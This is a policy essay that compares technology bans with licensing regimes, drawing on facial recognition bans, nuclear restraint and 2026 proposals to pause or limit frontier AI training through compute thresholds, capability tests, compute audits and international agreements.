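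The 100 articles that Birhane and colleagues studied show how large this effect can be. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had built by sharing news about capture, but in only 3 percent of the 75 chosen through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Some of the gap may reflect differences between news outlets, but anyone who had read only the first set would have thought lobbying far more prominent in the news than the Reuters search suggests.

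Technologies that governments gave up are also easy to forget, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that we therefore underestimate how often restraint works. His examples include weather weapons, radiological "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft. Of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most ended without a bomb.

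Many of those projects ended because of cost, doubts about whether they would work, or bureaucratic infighting. Only a few ended because of treaties, public pressure, or fear of the risks, so they are better evidence of whether countries can do without a technology than of whether bans hold. Maas also cautions that AI lacks some features that helped in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products.

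Counting only the bans that survived can also hide failures. Colorado legislators rejected a ban on police facial recognition in committee, so that count would omit it. A fair test would include every serious attempt, even those that never reached a vote. Bans would probably look weaker under that test than the surviving city bans suggest.

### Bans that were never complete

Some "bans" were not bans to begin with. The American chip rule required a licence from its first day, and Virginia's 2021 law let the legislature authorise exceptions. The European Parliament's full ban on live facial recognition was a negotiating position, and the Commission's original draft already had exceptions. Of the thirteen cases, only New Orleans clearly replaced a complete ban with a licence. Much more often, governments rejected a proposed ban and adopted a licence instead.

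Some plans to halt AI also include permissions from the start. The long-term moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would immediately allow some activities, such as using narrow AI in biology and medicine, and allow more as researchers came to understand AI better. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a plan that would require licensing above certain levels of computing power and prohibit AI that improves itself. Governments that adopted either plan and issued permits would be carrying it out as proposed.

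An opening bid can still affect the result, since Parliament was able to trade its full ban for a shorter list of crimes.

### Defeat, correction or progress?

Supporters of a full ban see a licence as a defeat for rights. *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act*, a civil society statement published by the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) in November 2023, demanded a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public places. A live search scans everyone who walks past, even when a judge has approved it. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually "only kicks in after the violation has taken place", and that the people affected often lack the means or the trust to complain.

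Tawana Petty told the Detroit city council in 2020 that the city was using facial recognition against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. After years of organised opposition, the council introduced an ordinance requiring community input before the city acquires surveillance technology. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this process absorbed the opposition without addressing its objections. A chance to comment on the next contract does little for people who object to the technology itself.

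Others see the change as a sensible correction. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called facial recognition a "valuable, force multiplying tool" (City of New Orleans, *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance*, 2022). The council had passed its ban with little evidence about its drawbacks. As murders rose, it reconsidered in public, as elected bodies are supposed to be able to do, and kept the bans on live recognition and predictive policing. But the police had no figures to show that facial recognition searches worked.

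A licence can also be better than no rule. New Orleans police once had other agencies run searches for them in secret. They now need a supervisor's approval and must report to the council, though they have not always complied. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, says an exception in the AI Act does not by itself make a practice legal, because national constitutions still apply.

These views differ partly over what to compare the licence with. Virginians have less protection from police facial recognition than they had in 2021, but more than people in most states. Laperruque found that 35 states had no statewide limit at the end of 2024.

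## What the record implies for a future ban or moratorium

A ban on training stronger AI models would be harder to keep than most of the bans that have survived, because companies, armies and millions of customers want those models. Some critics argue that campaigning for a ban makes good AI policy less likely. Supporters reply that the politics can change and that slower measures will not be enough. Even if supporters are right, they need an enforceable rule that officials cannot easily loosen.

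### The case against campaigning for a pause

In *Press Play To Continue*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped, because several private companies lead the field instead of one monopolist or a government, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a chip shortage limits how fast anyone can advance. If a pause disrupted this, the industry might regroup somewhere worse.

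A week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data centre moratorium, Leicht predicted that it would fail. Ideas that unite the outer wings of both parties rarely win 60 votes in the Senate, and moderates can show that they favour technology by condemning the moratorium. But Leicht's bigger fear is that a pause would pass and be badly designed. Groups worried about jobs or the environment have bigger lobbies than groups worried about catastrophe, so they would decide the details. Legislators facing an election would pass the domestic part and leave an international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to whichever countries stayed out.

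The Sanders bill supports some of this, since it lets companies keep training on the chips they have and relies on export controls instead of a treaty. But Leicht's expectations of Washington have changed. By November, Leicht (2026) thought the government would probably try to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*). If nobody has a careful method ready, officials may simply shut down a company or two or ban new models, which would be close to the June order on Anthropic's models.

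Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any government could enforce a worldwide limit on AI development. His Hoover Institution paper, *Regulating AI Development* (2026), compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count material. A biological weapons programme leaves fewer traces, though it may have to order dangerous DNA sequences from a commercial supplier. An AI model is a file, and a data centre training a model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather.

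Koonin also expects countries to sign limits on AI and then break them, as many did with greenhouse gas targets. They would have more reason to cheat this time because AI brings military power. The limits would also be unpopular at home, since doctors, farmers and teachers would have to give up tools that help them.

The two critics disagree about enforcement. Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". Leicht thinks a government could stop frontier development, at great cost, because it depends on huge data centres and a complicated supply chain. Who is right depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

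Koonin would still prohibit a few things by international agreement, including AI-assisted design of biological weapons and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a similar proposal. It argues that armies would keep humans in charge of lethal force whatever their rivals did, because a weapon that escalates by itself endangers its owner first. The war in Ukraine is evidence against this, because an army whose drones crash when jamming cuts their link to the operator has a strong reason to let the drones finish the attack without one.

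### The reply from supporters

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Under his plan, the pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

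Lifland agrees with Leicht that a domestic pause is not enough. Learning to build superintelligence safely could take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. They disagree about whether a domestic pause should come first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but a long pause would let them catch up.

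Supporters also point to public opinion. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll counts against Koonin's argument in June that the public objected to how companies use AI, not to its development, but it included no question about a ban. Olson's theory also gives reason to doubt that a majority with a mild preference will outlast companies with billions at stake.

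AI companies' employees may matter more. In July, over 1,000 of them signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA also began with the biologists who did the research. But most AI employees cannot stop their company's experiments the way those biologists could stop their own.

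Some company leaders now support a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He still rejects a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. It also proposes a federal law that would limit how quickly developers can use new models to build better ones.

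### A ban on training above 10^26 operations

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence ban: "No person may train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations." Anyone with access to the training records could check whether a developer had broken the ban, and few developers would be able to break it. An H200 chip performs almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 30,000 of these chips would need about 98 days to reach the limit, and a site with that many advanced chips is hard to hide.

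A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than that amount, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of those models had advanced the frontier and some had used far less than the limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models.

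Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects that figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, though it was for regulation rather than a ban.

Congress could also lower the ban's computing threshold, but each cut makes the ban harder to enforce. At 10^25 operations, 3,000 H200s could reach the limit in 98 days. At 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 300 could reach it in the same time. More universities and small companies would fall under the ban, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Congress would also have to keep lowering the threshold. If developers cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25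 in about two years.

Existing laws use such thresholds for milder purposes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, which gives its developer extra duties (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A US executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10^26. Developers would fight much harder over the threshold for a ban, because setting it too low would end some of their projects rather than just add unnecessary paperwork.

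A developer could also split the work by training one model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then using that model as the starting point for another run of the same size. Neither run would break the limit, but together they would use 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The ban would therefore have to count the training of every model from which a new one was derived. Even then, it would not count the computing a model uses to reason through a question after training, which Caputo identifies as another source of new capabilities.

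### Banning tested capabilities instead

Congress could instead ban models that can do something dangerous, such as carrying out AI research without human help. This rule would cover a dangerous model even if its developer had used little computing power. But a developer can test most of a model's abilities only after training it, so the ban would work better as a limit on using or releasing models than on making them.

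A law that named a particular test could also become useless once every new model passed that test. In November, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss, which developers can measure during training. Loss is higher the worse a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, for example, has a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

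In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in response and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan points out that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stop just short of a loss limit and still make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

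Officials can't easily reinterpret a limit on the number of computing operations, but the limit goes out of date. A capability test can keep up with the technology, but whoever chooses the test and judges borderline results would have much of the discretion of a licensing official, even if the law called the rule a ban. EU law sets a computing threshold and also lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A ban could likewise combine a fixed limit that nobody may waive with capability tests to catch more efficient models that fall below it.

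Amodei's proposal restricts how developers use a model once they have it. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. This short moratorium would start again with each such model, giving evaluators time to study the model before the company used it to build a successor.

Lifland likes the idea but thinks the delay is too short. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggests that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a longer delay. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors a cap on the share of computing that companies spend on improving their models over a delay, but describes combining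 the two as ideal.

### What auditors can and cannot show

A cap on research, like a ban on large training runs, requires someone to find out how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model, data and type of work. Each company would regularly publish how it divided its computing, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a limit reduces capabilities research from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent, and more than half then goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year.

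Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version of these audits would not be reliable enough if companies tried to cheat. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percentage points. That may be good enough for a cap on research, since a company that reported 15 percent might really be using as much as 21 percent.

An audit that is accurate about a company's overall effort would be much less useful for enforcing the ban on large training runs, because it can miss a single forbidden run. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H200s and hides 6 percent of its computing. The hidden share, equivalent to 60,000 H200s, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

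Companies could also use chips that never appear in the log. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research short of shutting down the chips depends on verified disclosures of how compute is allocated, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored hardware.

Kaplan's disclosure makes this problem worse. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that one proposed international agreement assumed inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to matter. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters matter too. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have used more. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for relying on computing limits,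 but it doesn't show that a small, hidden cluster can already train a frontier model.

Auditors would also need to know which work counts as improving a model's capabilities. A company might train a model to find security flaws and call this safety research, but the training may also make the model a better programmer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research.

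Outsiders have begun to get this kind of access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators used the company's internal data and freely published their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. This is a reasonable commercial concern, though for a ban, inspectors would have to be able to give the full evidence to a regulator or court, even if the public never saw it.

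All these methods work only if the company lets auditors in. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also have to believe that the other had declared all its data centres, including military ones.

### Exemptions and the power to lift the ban

Governments have often exempted themselves from AI rules, and the one-sentence ban might let them do so again if a court decides that "no person" excludes federal agencies. An explicit exemption for national security would be worse. The Pentagon could pay a company to train the forbidden model, and the company would keep the knowledge it gained. China would also have little reason to accept a limit that did not cover American military AI.

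The ban also sets no condition for resuming training. If Congress let the commerce secretary lift it once training was "safe", a later secretary could do so on little evidence, much as officials loosened the policy on H200 exports. Lifland's plan has a similar weakness, because somebody would have to decide that talks with China had failed, and a president who wanted to resume training could declare that they had after a few months.

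Amodei's waiting period suggests a partial solution. The responsible agency would have discretion to lengthen the period substantially, and a law could let it do that without letting it shorten the period. With the same approach, the ban might read:

> No person or government body may train an AI model using more than 10^25 operations, counting the training of every model from which it was derived. The regulator may lower this number but may not raise it. The ban ends only when Congress passes a law that ends it.

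This version has fewer gaps but would be harder to pass, since it covers more developers and applies to the armed forces. Congress could still repeal it with an ordinary statute, as Virginia's legislature replaced its near-ban on police facial recognition within a year. This version also does not restrict models trained abroad.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

None of the main international initiatives of late 2026 contains a prohibition on building or training AI.

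France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came closest to shared commitments. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

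Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework could include prohibitions, but Guterres was asking for a process. His earlier deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons was about to pass without a treaty.

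On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also warned about systems that improve themselves without human direction, and he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Negotiators could turn that principle into a ban on fully automated AI research, but they would first have to define how much human direction is enough, and the Geneva talks have spent years on a similar question about weapons.

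The American government has relied on voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies joined Trump in September in signing an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments would need something like it to discuss suspected breaches of a future ban, although a hotline does not itself restrict anyone.

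### Demanding a ban or a strict licence

If many proposed bans end as licences, campaigners could ask for a strict licence from the start and focus on its terms. The developer would have to prove to an outside authority that training was safe, and Congress could write a presumption of denial into the statute.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, but both want the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use as well as public releases. Support from an AI company's chief executive and a prominent advocate of a pause is a good start for a bill. But a power to block is weaker than a strict licence, because the developer can go ahead if the regulator never reaches a decision.

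New Orleans illustrates the risk of asking only for a ban. The council had dropped its draft approval rules in favour of prohibitions, so it had no licensing system in place when it lifted the facial recognition ban. A working system might have been easier to defend, though the police might have ignored that too.

Supporters of a ban argue that demanding one leads to stricter licensing. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Leicht doubts that it applies to AI, because moderates were not offering a milder version of the pause. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the Sanders bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

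Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, now looks like the moderate version that Leicht could not find in the spring. The bill is some evidence for the supporters' view, but the summer's AI incidents and the employees' letter could explain it just as well.

The European Parliament gave up its demand for a full ban on live facial recognition in exchange for a shorter list of crimes for which police could use it. It had leverage because national governments needed its vote. A demand for a ban probably wins more concessions when those making it can withhold something the other side wants, but campaigners for an AI pause have no vote in Congress to withhold.

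State legislators may have leverage to secure strict federal licensing. OpenAI wants a federal law that overrides state rules on frontier AI, and a state moratorium would give companies a stronger reason to accept a strict federal licence in exchange. Amodei opposes such a trade, arguing that federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that approach, states would keep the power to pass a moratorium, but Congress could not offer companies relief from one in return for accepting a licence.

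Campaigners could also put a ban and a licence requirement in the same bill. It would ban everyone from training models above a fixed number of operations, and require a licence for training between that number and a lower limit. If Congress later repealed the ban, the licence requirement would automatically extend to the larger runs. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras had no such fallback, so no licensing regime replaced it when it expired in 2023.
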